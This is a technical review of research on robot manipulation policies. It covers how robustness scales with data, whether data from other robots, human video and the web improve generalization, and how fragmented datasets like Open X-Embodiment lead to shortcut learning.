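Robustness to camera viewpoint seems to improve much more slowly than robustness to the changes Lin and colleagues tested. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) trained policies partly on static scenes, each shown in several altered versions. With ten versions per scene, going from 100 to 10,000 scenes raised the success rate under a changed camera perspective from 27% to 43%. Fitting a power law to the corresponding failure rates, 73% and 57%, gives an exponent of about 0.05, compared with 0.47 to 0.84 for Lin and colleagues' environments. The methods and tasks differ, and two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, but a difference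 this large suggests that robustness doesn't improve at a single rate. With 10,000 scenes, going from 5 to 20 versions of each also raised success, from 38% to 48%.

*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) also reports different effects from adding objects and adding places. It used trial and error to improve policies that had already learned from other data. Practising with more objects made them better than the starting policy on both unseen objects and unseen scenes. Practising in more scenes, up to 16, hardly helped with unseen objects. The paper's explanation is that a new object may require a new grasp, whereas a new scene mostly changes the appearance and layout around a familiar motion. Lin and colleagues found that new environments were harder than new objects, but their new objects were other bottles or mice, which the robot could handle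 in much the same way. Trial and error sometimes made policies worse at handling objects further from the training set.

Adding places and objects doesn't guarantee finer control. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats breadth and precision as largely separate goals, arguing that a policy can cope with new settings while its demonstrations still limit how precisely it moves. Some tasks require both breadth and precision, such as pushing a plug into a socket in an unfamiliar room.

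### Slower progress on unfamiliar tasks

For a view across the whole field, Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, collected 327 papers and looked for experiments that varied the amount of data, the size of the model or the computing power. They fitted each experiment separately with

error rate = (A/D)^α + E

where D is the amount of data, E is the part of the error that more data doesn't remove, and A and α are fitted numbers. The error rate is 100% minus the success rate. Across 131 data experiments, α averaged 0.276. For familiar tasks the average was 0.389, and for unfamiliar ones it was 0.155.

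At those averages, halving the part of the error that more data can remove takes about six times as much data for familiar tasks and almost 90 times as much for unfamiliar ones. Both curves plot success, but only the one for unfamiliar tasks measures it under shift. The difference suggests that a curve measured in a familiar laboratory may not hold elsewhere.

These averages are uncertain because they rest on only 15 familiar and 27 unfamiliar experiments, which mostly come from different papers and tasks. Many experiments had very few data points, with a minimum of three. A formula with three adjustable numbers can often pass exactly through three points, so a good fit is weak evidence. Sartor and Thompson also analyzed only exponents in the range where more data helps, but with diminishing returns, which excludes some experiments where more data didn't help.

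Sartor and Thompson's exponents aren't directly comparable with Lin and colleagues' steeper ones, because D is the number of demonstrations or similar records, while Lin and colleagues' X is the number of places or objects. Since repeated demonstrations in one place soon stop helping, datasets that grew without adding many places should produce shallower curves.

### The curves from industry

Companies have trained on far more data than any of these studies, but most of their published curves show prediction error. In November 2025, Generalist announced a model trained on 270,000 hours of manipulation recorded in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* fits the error in predicting the next action with L(D) = (D_c/D)^α, where D is the number of pretraining trajectories and D_c and α are fitted constants.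 The company measured this error after further training on each of 16 sets of tasks. It reports that models with one billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while models with six or seven billion kept improving.

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a lower prediction error did not always mean better performance on the robot. When they varied environments and objects together in the pouring task, prediction error and robot scores were closely correlated. But when they varied only the objects, the error rose at 16 objects although the robot did better. Elsewhere, a policy whose vision was only partly fine-tuned had a lower error than the fully fine-tuned one (0.0049 against 0.006) but also a lower robot score (0.72 against 0.90). Prediction error, like training loss, doesn't measure how errors compound.

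Generalist did test GEN-0 on robots, in blind comparisons. Models with more pretraining succeeded more often after training on 5.6 hours of task-specific data, and some tasks reached 99% success with more than 550 hours. The company doesn't give separate results for places missing from the task data. It also plots its curve against the total amount of data, so the curve can't show how much of the improvement came from new places.

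Generalist's *GEN-1*, announced in April 2026 as the successor to GEN-0, was trained on over half a million hours of data. The company reports that it averaged 99% success on several tasks, such as folding boxes and packing phones, after about one hour of robot data for each. GEN-0 averaged 64% on the same tasks, and a model without pretraining averaged 19%. The robots repeated some of these tasks hundreds of times in a row, which is impressive evidence of reliability in familiar settings. The rise from 64% to 99% also reflects new training methods, and Generalist hasn't separated their effect from that of the extra data.

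Xiaomi, the electronics company, published a similar curve in July 2026, again plotting prediction error. Xiaomi (2026) reports that this error fell steadily as its model and dataset grew, using 100,000 hours of hand-held-gripper data from more than 1,700 kinds of setting.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, plots prediction error over eight months of training. It also reports success rates on ten short tasks of 59% after a single demonstration and 83% after brief training on five minutes of data per task. These figures measure how quickly the model learns a task, not how well it copes when the table or the camera changes. The company shows examples of the briefly trained models handling new objects and surroundings, but gives no success rates under those conditions. It says skills learned from a single demonstration are still more brittle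 than those learned by fine-tuning.

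## Do data from other robots, from people and from the web add robustness?

Recording one robot in dozens of homes is slow and expensive. Recordings of other robots already exist, video of people working with their hands is cheap to make, and the web supplies more images and text than any laboratory could collect. Many papers report that such data improve "generalization", but they use the word for three different claims.

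One claim is that data from people or other robots can teach a robot new skills, such as sorting eggs by colour when its own recordings never show this. Another is that other data speed up adaptation, so a laboratory needs fewer demonstrations to get a new arm working. The third is that they make a robot more robust, so if it can already put a carrot on a plate, it still does so when the tablecloth changes.

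Extra data can make a policy more robust in one way but not another. In the RT-2-X experiments, data from other robots nearly tripled the success rate on skills learned from those robots but made no measurable difference in unfamiliar surroundings.

### Familiar and shifted conditions, scored apart

Lin, Arora and colleagues tested robustness most directly in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, a 2026 conference paper written mostly at the Toyota Research Institute. They trained 89 policies, drawing on about 4,000 hours of robot and human manipulation and 50 million samples of images and text. They then ran 58,000 attempts in simulation and 2,835 on real robots.

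Every policy combined PaliGemma2, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, with a network that generates actions. The baseline learned only from the target robot, a pair of Franka arms, using 523 hours of demonstrations of 403 tasks. Other policies added one kind of data each:

- images with questions and answers about what objects are and where they are
- written descriptions of the target robot's own movements, produced by a simple script or by the language model GPT-5
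- 1,150 hours of demonstrations from 12 other robot setups, taken from Open X-Embodiment
- 2,271 hours of video from cameras that people wore, turned into either GPT-5 descriptions or latent actions
- robot actions recoded as discrete tokens, either almost without loss (FAST) or in a much more compressed form (VQ-VAE)

In simulation, each policy attempted 13 familiar tasks and 8 new ones. It made 50 attempts per task in conditions that matched the training data and 50 more with changed lighting, backgrounds, textures, colours and camera settings. The score on familiar tasks comes from 650 attempts per condition, so luck could explain a difference of about five percentage points but not much more.

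| Data added | Familiar tasks, unchanged conditions | Changed conditions | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with questions and answers | no significant change | better | better |
| Scripted descriptions of the robot's movements | no significant change | better | better |
| GPT-5 descriptions of the robot's movements | no significant change | better | better, by more than with scripted ones |
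| Demonstrations from other robots | no significant change | better | better |
| GPT-5 descriptions of human video | no significant change | better | better |
| Latent actions from human video | no significant change | no gain reported | better only as a separate first phase |
| FAST tokens | no significant change | no gain | worse |
| VQ-VAE tokens | no significant change | slightly worse | marginally better |

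Five kinds of data raised success under changed conditions without significantly changing it under familiar ones. This narrowed the gap between the two, so these policies became less brittle in the sense used here. In the DROID team's tests, however, success rose under both conditions and the gap didn't shrink.

Latent actions did little overall. A first phase of training on them improved performance on new tasks when training on the target robot followed. But when the Toyota team followed that phase with training on all the robot data, including other robots' demonstrations, it added nothing, which suggests that the earlier gain came from the extra training time. Latent actions still helped when the target robot had little data of its own. The team suspects that FAST tokens did harm because they are so exact, and that learning to reproduce them may push the vision-language model towards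 precise motor commands and away from features that carry over to new situations.

Other robots' demonstrations helped most in a first phase of training, before the policy trained on the target robot alone. Mixing them into the second phase too added little. Descriptions of human video and questions about images helped in both phases, probably because they kept supplying knowledge that the robot data lacked.

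A policy trained on all the useful kinds of data succeeded in 72.6% of attempts at new simulated tasks. Lin, Arora and colleagues call this a 36.4% improvement. Their wording suggests the figure is relative, which would put the baseline at about 53%. On real robots, the policy completed an average of 69.4% of each task when following pick-and-place instructions, an improvement of 45.3%. The real-robot tests included reworded instructions and unfamiliar objects.

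A longer version of the paper, from February 2026, offers an explanation for these gains. The team extracted the vision-language models from the trained policies and tested them on standard benchmarks of image and text understanding. The model from the baseline, which was also the policy that generalized worst, had lost all ability to produce language. Training on robot data alone had damaged the knowledge that the policy started with. Adding questions about images to the training prevented this damage and made the model better on most of the benchmarks than it had been before any robot training.

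This may also explain why other robots' data made the Toyota policies more robust but not RT-2-X. RT-2-X was compared with a policy that already trained on web images and text alongside its robot data. Toyota's baseline did not, so any additional data could help it more. The combined Toyota policy still gained as the team added each source, with other robots' data last, so web data and other robots' data are probably not complete substitutes.

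The study varied lighting, textures and cameras only in simulation, and varied them together, so a policy could have improved at coping with new textures and still fail when someone moves the camera. Its image questions came from collections made for robotics, and many were about pointing to objects and judging where they are, so ordinary web captions might help less.

*EgoX* (2026) also reports results separately for familiar and changed conditions, on six task-robot pairs. Adding other robots' demonstrations to a policy pretrained on human video improved performance in familiar conditions on five of the six. Adding the target robot's own demonstrations of other tasks improved performance in changed conditions on all six. A laboratory that wants robustness may therefore benefit more reliably from recording its own robot doing many tasks than from using recordings of other robots.

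### When more robots lower the score

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, concluded that pooling data from different robots often causes negative transfer, which seems to contradict Toyota's conclusion. Their policy joins a vision-language model with two billion parameters to an action network with 0.7 billion. They pretrained it on four mixtures, each adding a new kind of data to the previous one.

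The smallest mixture held selected parts of Open X-Embodiment, including DROID and Bridge. The team then added real recordings from other collections, including two-armed robots and hands with fingers, then simulated robots, and finally recordings that use joint angles instead of gripper movements. They fine-tuned each policy on five demonstrations per task for the simulated benchmark LIBERO and 50 per task for RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. In one version of the LIBERO test, they froze the vision-language model during fine-tuning, so that the policy had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

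| Pretraining data | LIBERO, vision-language model frozen | LIBERO, everything fine-tuned | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on robots | 66.9% | 81.9% | 45.1% |
| Open X-Embodiment | 77.3% | 86.4% | 54.7% |
| + other real robots | 73.8% | 84.0% | 48.8% |
| + simulated robots | 72.1% | 83.7% | 49.6% |
| + joint-angle recordings | 75.1% | 84.5% | 50.0% |

Pretraining on any of the four mixtures was better than no robot pretraining. The added data did harm only relative to pretraining on Open X-Embodiment alone. Most of that harm came with the first addition, which lowered the success rate of RoboCasa policies by 5.9 points. The largest drop was in opening doors and drawers, from 72.3% to 60.5%.

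Tests on a real Franka arm gave similar results. The operators didn't know which policy they were running, and each policy made ten attempts at each of four tasks. All the pretrained policies did much better than the one without robot pretraining, but the policy pretrained on the mixture with simulated robots did worse on three tasks than the one pretrained on Open X-Embodiment alone.

Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to interference between robots, but less training on the most relevant recordings could produce the same decline without any interference. The standard training run uses about 61 million examples, a third of the 180 million in the full mixture. If every mixture was trained for the same number of steps, each addition also reduced the time spent on Open X-Embodiment. That matters because both benchmarks simulate a Franka arm, the arm used in DROID.

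The two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. Both found that demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment helped a different target setup. Toyota used only a selected part of that pool, with observations and actions in the same format as the target robot's. It did not then add data from fingered hands or recordings of joint angles. Model size is unlikely to explain the difference, since both policies have around three billion parameters.

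The studies also measured different things. Wang and colleagues scored policies after brief fine-tuning on the tasks they then performed, so the scores are evidence about adaptation. None of the scores compares performance under familiar and changed conditions. A data mixture that lowers a RoboCasa score by six points might make the policy either more or less sensitive to a new tablecloth, and these tests wouldn't show which.

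### Skills from video of people

Physical Intelligence studied whether a robot can learn from recordings of human hands (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*). The researchers recorded people wearing a camera on the head and one on each wrist, for three to five hours per task. Software tracked their hands in three dimensions, so hand movements could serve as actions in the same way as gripper movements. The policy learned only from robot data when to open and close its gripper.

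The researchers then fine-tuned π0.5 on equal parts of human data and robot data from the most similar task. In every test, the robot had to do something that appeared only in the human recordings:

| Task | What only people had shown | Robot data only | With human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack | the test home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy the top of a dresser | the test home | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | new objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
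| Pack eggs into two cartons | sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The policy trained only on robot data packed the eggs without regard to colour, so its 57% is close to chance. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), describes the overall improvement as roughly twofold. That fits the spice rack and the dresser, but the average of the four published scores rises from about 42% to 66%, which is closer to one and a half times.

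More surprisingly, the benefit of human recordings depended on how varied the pretraining data was. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models pretrained on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the variety of scenes and tasks in the company's data for the target types of robot. A final version added data from other kinds of robot. Human recordings did not help at 0% or 25%. At 50% they still did not help on the dresser task, and may have done harm. They clearly helped at 75% and 100%, and helped most when pretraining also included other robots.

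The egg task shows the effect most clearly. According to Physical Intelligence, policies fine-tuned on robot data alone stopped improving once pretraining included about 60% of the full variety of data, while those also fine-tuned on human data kept improving as variety increased. More robot data made the policy better at learning from people, even though none of it showed eggs being sorted by colour.

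The researchers also examined the models' internal features. Human and robot images produced separate clusters of features after little pretraining, but the clusters overlapped after varied pretraining. This overlap presumably lets a policy apply what it learns from a human hand to a robot gripper. The overlap and the benefit grew together, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other.

These results are stronger evidence that human video teaches robots new skills than that it makes them more robust. The spice-rack and dresser tests took place in homes that were new to the robot, but people had already recorded themselves tidying there. Human video can be an easy way to prepare a robot for a particular home, but the experiment doesn't show that video from a hundred homes would prepare it for one where nobody had filmed.

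Another Physical Intelligence model learned new skills from robots instead of people. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report in *π0.7* that the model folded a T-shirt on a robot whose training data contained no laundry folding. It did about as well as expert operators on their first attempts at controlling that robot. Only the combination of robot and task was new, because the model had already trained on data from that robot.

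Human video also has limits that more hours may not remove. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept the amount of robot training fixed and varied how much of an 1,850-hour collection of human video the models used. It tested a VLA and a world-action model, which predicts future video along with actions. Using all of the human data instead of 1% led to 10% to 20% lower errors in predicting where the robot's wrist should move. Errors in wrist rotation and finger position did not fall consistently, perhaps because human and robot hands differ too much or because software tracks fingers poorly.

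After fine-tuning on a simulated humanoid, the VLA's success rose from 38.3% to 43.8% and the world-action model's from 39.6% to 45.4%. With 240 attempts per policy, luck could explain either gain, though the similar improvement in both models is somewhat reassuring. These tests used ordinary conditions, so the gains count as better adaptation rather than robustness. Variety seemed to matter more than hours. Models trained on one human dataset made wrist errors 2.8 to 5.7 times as large as those of models trained on a similar amount of data from several datasets. However, Yuan and colleagues note that the robot data also differed between these models, so variety may explain only part of the gap.

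### Less data for a new task or robot

The evidence for faster adaptation is the most consistent of the three. An earlier Toyota study, *pretrained large behavior models accelerate robot learning*, found that policies pretrained on almost 1,700 hours of robot data could learn new tasks from a third to a fifth of the usual amount of data. This advantage appeared in difficult settings with varied surroundings, so pretraining may also have made the policies somewhat more robust.

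In their later study, Lin, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned policies on 200 demonstrations of each of three long tasks, such as packing a string bag. The policy with all the useful kinds of data completed an average of 90.2% of each task, outperforming both a policy pretrained only on the target robot's data and one without pretraining. Those two policies often failed at precise steps, such as fitting a cap onto a bottle. None of the added images and text showed the robot how to fit a cap, so better scene understanding apparently helped the policy learn fine movements from the demonstrations.

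Some of this benefit extends to robots that pretraining didn't include. The additional robot pretraining in *Beyond Data Scaling* used only a single Franka arm and a two-armed AgileX robot. After fine-tuning on a simulated humanoid, the model succeeded in 54.0% of attempts, compared with 48.8% for the strongest earlier model and 37.0% for π0.5. The models differ in more than their pretraining data, so the lead can't be attributed to the data alone.

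### Robots missing from the training data

Controlling an unfamiliar robot with no fine-tuning is much harder. In *LAP*, Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) tested this on three robots: a Franka arm with a new gripper and wrist camera, a six-jointed YAM arm and a seven-jointed Kinova. Each robot made 20 attempts at two tasks, such as putting an object in a container or pulling a tissue from a box.

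Five publicly released VLAs, including OpenVLA and a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on DROID, all scored zero. The π0.5 version worked well on the standard DROID setup but failed completely on the same kind of arm with a different gripper and wrist camera.

The researchers' own model, LAP-3B, succeeded in over 50% of attempts on average. Like many of the models that failed, it was trained mainly on Open X-Embodiment, but the team described actions differently during training. The vision-language model learned to predict short phrases such as "move forward 5 cm" instead of arbitrary tokens. A program produced these phrases automatically from the recorded movements. A smaller network still generated the continuous actions.

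To isolate the effect of this choice, Zha and colleagues trained other policies with the same architecture and data, changing only the action representation. LAP-3B succeeded about twice as often as the best of these, a difference of roughly 30 percentage points, which is too large to be explained by luck with 120 attempts per policy. So the shared data already contained enough information for substantial transfer to new robots, but the usual training methods failed to extract it.

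This agrees with the Toyota results, in which written descriptions of movements helped and FAST tokens did not. A vision-language model has already learned what words such as "forward" mean, and they mean the same thing for every robot. LAP-3B needed only about 40% as many demonstrations as comparable policies when the team fine-tuned it on a new arm, so the method also helps with adaptation.

LAP-3B could control a new arm about half the time, but the test didn't measure robustness, such as how much its success rate drops when the lighting or the table changes. All of the robots were also single arms, so the results don't show whether the method would work on a humanoid.

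*RDT2* (2026) changes even more at once, testing its model with a robot, place, objects and instructions that are all missing from the training data. The tests use Franka and UR5e arms and over 100 objects. The model learned from people using hand-held UMI grippers, and Zha and colleagues point out that this approach assumes the new robot has the same gripper and wrist camera as the recording device. Much of the new robot therefore matches the training data, because its camera shows the same fingers from the same angle whichever arm holds them.

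Including an arm in the training data does not guarantee that a policy will work on it. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a test of OpenVLA on a real UR5e without fine-tuning, in a setup that recreated the conditions of an existing UR5 dataset as closely as possible. The arm moved smoothly, but in almost the same way whatever was in front of it.

### What decides whether other data help or harm?

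Four conditions seem to determine the sign of transfer, though few studies have varied them one at a time.

Data from other robots helps only if their bodies and camera views are similar enough. RoboNet's Baxter results hinted at this, since pretraining on the similar-looking Sawyer alone did at least as well as pretraining on every robot. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) found a similar pattern for walking robots that learned from fixed recordings. Several four-legged robots, which had many similar bodies in the dataset, gained from shared training, while two-legged robots, which had few, got much worse. The harm appeared only when the dataset contained many poor attempts. With expert recordings, shared training worked as well as training each robot separately.

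Differences in camera view are easier to overcome than differences in robot body. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026), in *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, fine-tuned π0.5 with a small, fixed number of demonstrations and varied how they chose the data from other robots. When the camera or the appearance of the scene differed, a broad random range of views and textures worked best, even better than examples chosen to match the target. When the gripper or arm differed, random variety helped much less, but matched pairs of demonstrations, in which two robots did the same task in the same scene along similar paths, worked.

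Replacing part of a large unpaired dataset with such pairs improved success on real robots by 22.5% on average. The size of that gain is uncertain because the real tests used only five starting positions, but the simulated tests used 100 and showed an average gain of 19%. The finding about views is more relevant to ordinary shift. Data from other robots may help a policy handle a moved camera mainly because other laboratories put their cameras in different places, and a laboratory could get the same variety by moving its own.

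A policy that identifies its robot by sight can also mistake it for another that looks similar. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) argues that similar-looking robots may respond differently to the same command, which becomes a bigger problem as a dataset gains more robots.

The actions also need to mean the same thing across robots. Wang and colleagues compared actions measured in a fixed frame with actions measured from the gripper's position. With everything fine-tuned on LIBERO, pretraining lowered success by 0.9 points for the fixed frame and raised it by 2.6 points for the gripper's frame. On RoboCasa, pretraining raised success by 2.5 points for the fixed frame and 4.9 points for the gripper's frame. These differences are small, and the two frames did equally well on the real robot, so this is weaker evidence than the LAP comparison.

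Even when datasets use the same coordinates, people and robots do the same task in different ways and with different skill. Ai and colleagues argue that a policy trained on such a mixture without labels averages the strategies and performs worse. π0.7 therefore learns from prompts that give each episode's speed and quality and mark any mistakes. At test time, the prompt specifies fast, high-quality work without mistakes. The team found that, with these labels, more varied data improved the policy and low-quality episodes did no harm.

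The third condition is enough model capacity, as the small RT-1-X showed when it underfit its training data. But a bigger model doesn't help by itself. Zha and colleagues trained models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on the same robot data. When actions were described in words, prediction error on held-out data kept falling as the models grew. When actions were encoded as FAST tokens, the error levelled off and then rose. The comparison didn't measure success on a robot, and the held-out data came from the same datasets as the training data.

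The last condition is how much data the target robot already has. Data from other sources help most when it has little, which is why latent actions improved Toyota's policies only in that case and RT-1-X helped with small datasets but not large ones. Borrowed data can also replace better data instead of adding to it. In *EWAM* (2026), a policy fine-tuned on 90 robot episodes succeeded 70% of the time, while one fine-tuned on 60 robot episodes and 30 human ones succeeded 40% of the time. Pretraining on human data raised the mixed policy's success rate to 60%. The mixed policy had a third fewer robot episodes, so its lower score may reflect the missing robot data rather than harm from the human recordings.

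## Why can a policy trained on a million trajectories still be brittle?

SIMPLER is a simulator that recreates scenes from two parts of Open X-Embodiment, the Bridge data and Google's RT-1 data. In one SIMPLER test, three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment were told to put a spoon on a towel, but all three consistently went for a Coke can instead. The spoon task comes from Bridge, while picking up Coke cans occurs only in RT-1. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, attribute the mistake to shortcut learning. On their account, the scene looked like the RT-1 recordings, so the policies did what robots do in those recordings and ignored the instruction.

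Pooling datasets stops the kitchen from predicting the task only if people record the same tasks in many kitchens. If each laboratory records its own tasks in its own kitchen, the pooled dataset contains many kitchens, but each one still predicts the task. Xing and colleagues call such a dataset fragmented, meaning that each part is uniform and the parts barely overlap.

Xing and colleagues also argue that a shortage of data can't be the cause, because Open X-Embodiment has over a million episodes, while vision-language models typically learn from fewer than a million images and still generalize well. This comparison is misleading because figures that low cover only the last stage of training, when developers join an image network to a language model after both have learned from far more data. LAION-400M, a web collection they use for comparison elsewhere in the paper, has 400 million captioned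 images. A shortage of data may therefore still be part of the problem, but the argument that shortcuts make policies brittle doesn't depend on this comparison.

### How well does the scene predict the task?

Xing and colleagues divide the factors that vary between trajectories into two groups. The task-relevant factors, u, such as the instruction, the target object and its position, determine the right action. The task-irrelevant factors, v, include the camera viewpoint and the background. A policy still needs to account for the viewpoint to work out where an object is, but the viewpoint gives no information about which object the person wants.

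A shortcut becomes available when u and v are correlated in the training data. Two quantities from information theory measure this. The entropy of a variable is the average number of bits needed to specify its value:

H(u) = −Σ p(u) log₂ p(u)

An object that never changes has an entropy of 0 bits, and four equally likely objects have an entropy of 2 bits. Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable reveals about the other, where H(u, v) is the entropy of the pair:

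I(u, v) = H(u) + H(v) − H(u, v)

Dividing 2I(u, v) by H(u) + H(v) gives the normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (each variable determines the other).

Now suppose that two laboratories contribute equal amounts of data and have no objects or viewpoints in common. Within each laboratory, u and v are independent. Specifying the object in a random trajectory takes one bit to say which laboratory it came from, plus the average entropy within a laboratory:

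H(u) = 1 + [H(u₁) + H(u₂)]/2

The same holds for v. Seeing the viewpoint reveals the laboratory and nothing more about the object, so I(u, v) is exactly 1 bit. Let C be the sum of the four entropies within the laboratories, H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂). Then

normalised mutual information = 2/(2 + C/2) = 4/(C + 4)

The table shows some example cases. Their values come from the formula, except in the third row, where the laboratories share an object and the value comes directly from the definitions.

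| What each laboratory records | H(u) | H(v) | I(u, v) | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object from one viewpoint | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four objects from four viewpoints | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| One object of its own and one shared object, in equal amounts, from one viewpoint | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| One object from four viewpoints | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the first case, the viewpoint determines what to pick up, so a policy can ignore the instruction and still fit the training data perfectly. In the second, the viewpoint only narrows eight objects to four, and the policy needs the instruction to choose among them. In the third, the shared object appears from both viewpoints, so neither viewpoint determines what to pick up.

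The last row shows a weakness in the measure. Adding viewpoints without adding objects halves the score, but each viewpoint still determines the object, so the shortcut fits the training data as well as it did in the first case.

A real pool also contains far more than two sub-datasets. The same calculation for 27 equal sub-datasets, each with four objects and four viewpoints, gives 0.70 instead of 0.33, because recognising the source narrows 108 objects to four. This supports Xing and colleagues' warning that adding more data fragmented in the same way can make generalization worse.

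The paper gives an upper limit on the correlation for laboratories that partly overlap, but the proof works only if each shared object or viewpoint is equally common in both. Suppose both laboratories use the same two objects and the same two viewpoints. The first chooses the cup 90% of the time and, independently, the left camera 90% of the time, while the second chooses each only 10% of the time. The paper's limit is then zero, but the true correlation is 0.32, almost as high as in the second case. Sharing objects and viewpoints therefore doesn't help much if each laboratory rarely uses the ones the other mostly uses.

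### How fragmented is Open X-Embodiment?

Xing and colleagues examined 27 sub-datasets from the pool, a selection that several teams have used to train policies. They took the first image of each episode and used two pretrained vision networks to turn it into a list of numbers, its features. Their diversity score for a sub-dataset is

diversity = 1 / average of exp(−t‖x − y‖²)

where x and y are the features of two random episodes, scaled to length 1, and t is set to 20. If all the images were identical, the score would be 1.

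Every sub-dataset scored well below the web image collections, and even DROID fell short by several orders of magnitude. The ranking is more informative than the ratios between scores, because the score grows exponentially with distance. Adding 0.35 to every squared distance, on a scale from 0 to 4, multiplies the score by 1,000.

The sub-datasets had very few instructions in common. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appeared in more than one sub-dataset, and only 13 of the 351 pairs of sub-datasets (3.7%) shared any task. Most sub-datasets had fewer than ten tasks. These counts probably overstate the separation, since two laboratories may describe the same task in different words. The features of instructions from different sub-datasets were more similar than those of captions from different web collections, because so many laboratories had recorded picking, placing, opening and closing.

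When the team plotted the image features, the robot sub-datasets formed separate clusters while the web collections intermingled. But web collections are easier to tell apart than such a plot suggests. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports that modern networks easily recognise which collection a photograph comes from. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), a network did so for three large collections with 82% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%. Robotics is therefore not unusual in having recognisable sources, and how much the source reveals probably matters more. Knowing which web collection a photograph came from hardly narrows down its caption, whereas knowing which laboratory recorded a scene may leave only a handful of possible tasks.

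Xing and colleagues looked only at opening images because later ones usually change little. An opening image shows roughly where objects are, but the features mix this with everything else in view and contain nothing about how the robot then moves. The team acknowledges that it couldn't measure the diversity of task-relevant factors such as object positions and possible grasps. DROID's grasp positions are unusually well spread, so it may be more varied in task-relevant factors than its image score suggests.

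Some sub-datasets are also fragmented internally. In a Carnegie Mellon University dataset recorded on a Stretch robot, the scene and the task change together. In a Berkeley dataset recorded on a UR5 arm, the tasks changed between recording sessions, and so did the view, because people were moving about in the background. Both cases violate the assumption that u and v are independent within a laboratory, so the correlation is stronger than the formula gives. Language Table also splits into clusters because the lighting occasionally changed, but this is harmless because people recorded the same tasks under each kind of lighting.

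### Swapping the camera views in simulation

Xing and colleagues tested whether this structure causes shortcuts by building small fragmented datasets in LIBERO. In every task the robot had to put a bowl on a red plate, but the bowl's starting position varied. Each dataset had two sub-datasets, each with its own set of starting positions and its own range of camera viewpoints. The team tested each policy with these pairings swapped. Only one bowl was present, so a policy that used the viewpoint as a shortcut reached for a place with no bowl.

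The experiment tested three policies: a diffusion policy that receives no instruction, a small VLA called MiniVLA, and π0. The first two were trained from scratch, and π0 was fine-tuned from its pretrained version. People watched the videos and gave each attempt a score of 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous one and 0 for none. A policy's average score is its shortcut degree.

With narrow, widely separated viewpoint ranges, all three policies relied on the shortcut completely and never succeeded in the swapped tests, even π0, which had been pretrained on large robot datasets. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced the shortcut degree and eventually produced some successes. More starting positions also helped the two policies that receive instructions, but not the diffusion policy.

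The team widened each range of viewpoints while keeping its centre fixed, which also brought the edges of the two ranges closer together. Greater diversity within each sub-dataset and a smaller distance between them could both have contributed to the improvement, so the experiment separates these two causes less cleanly than the theory does.

In another test, adding viewpoints made performance worse. Xing and colleagues trained MiniVLA on ten tasks, first with two viewpoints, each used for five tasks, and then with a different viewpoint for each task. Success in the swapped tests fell to zero because viewpoint and task had become more closely linked. The normalised mutual information between them rose from 0.46 to 1. A laboratory that moves its camera only when it starts a new task will create the same problem, even though its dataset contains many camera angles.

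The theory so far explains why a policy could follow the viewpoint, but not why it would follow the viewpoint rather than the instruction, which predicts the task equally well in the most fragmented datasets. Xing and colleagues suggest that training favours whichever input differs most between sub-datasets. They show this for a linear model, in which the weights on widely varying inputs change fastest at the start of training. In Open X-Embodiment, images differ more between sub-datasets than instructions do, so a policy would learn to rely on images first. But VLAs are far from linear, and in later experiments not all of them behaved this way.

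### A third object as a bridge

Xing and colleagues repeated the swap on a real arm with two cameras. π0 learned to put a tissue bag on a plate from 20 demonstrations filmed by the left camera, and a snack bag from 20 filmed by the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time. When the team asked for one bag but used the other bag's camera, π0 often picked up the wrong one.

They then tried two remedies. The first added demonstrations of a third object, a piece of paper, filmed from both viewpoints. The second used an image generator to show each existing demonstration from the other camera's viewpoint.

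| Training data | Shortcut degree | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Plus a third object from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| Plus synthetic views from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object worked even though the robot never saw either bag from the "wrong" camera. The third row of the earlier table shows the same situation, with the shared object lowering the correlation from 1 to 0.4. Yang and colleagues' paired demonstrations may work similarly, by giving two robot bodies a shared task.

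Each of the two swapped pairings was tried ten times, so these rates correspond to 4, 15 and 11 successes out of 20. Luck is very unlikely to explain the rise from 4 to 15. The rise from 4 to 11 is only slightly larger than luck might produce, and the difference between the two remedies could easily be chance. Adding the third object also added demonstrations. The theory predicts that more demonstrations of the original two objects, filmed as before, wouldn't have helped, but the team didn't test this.

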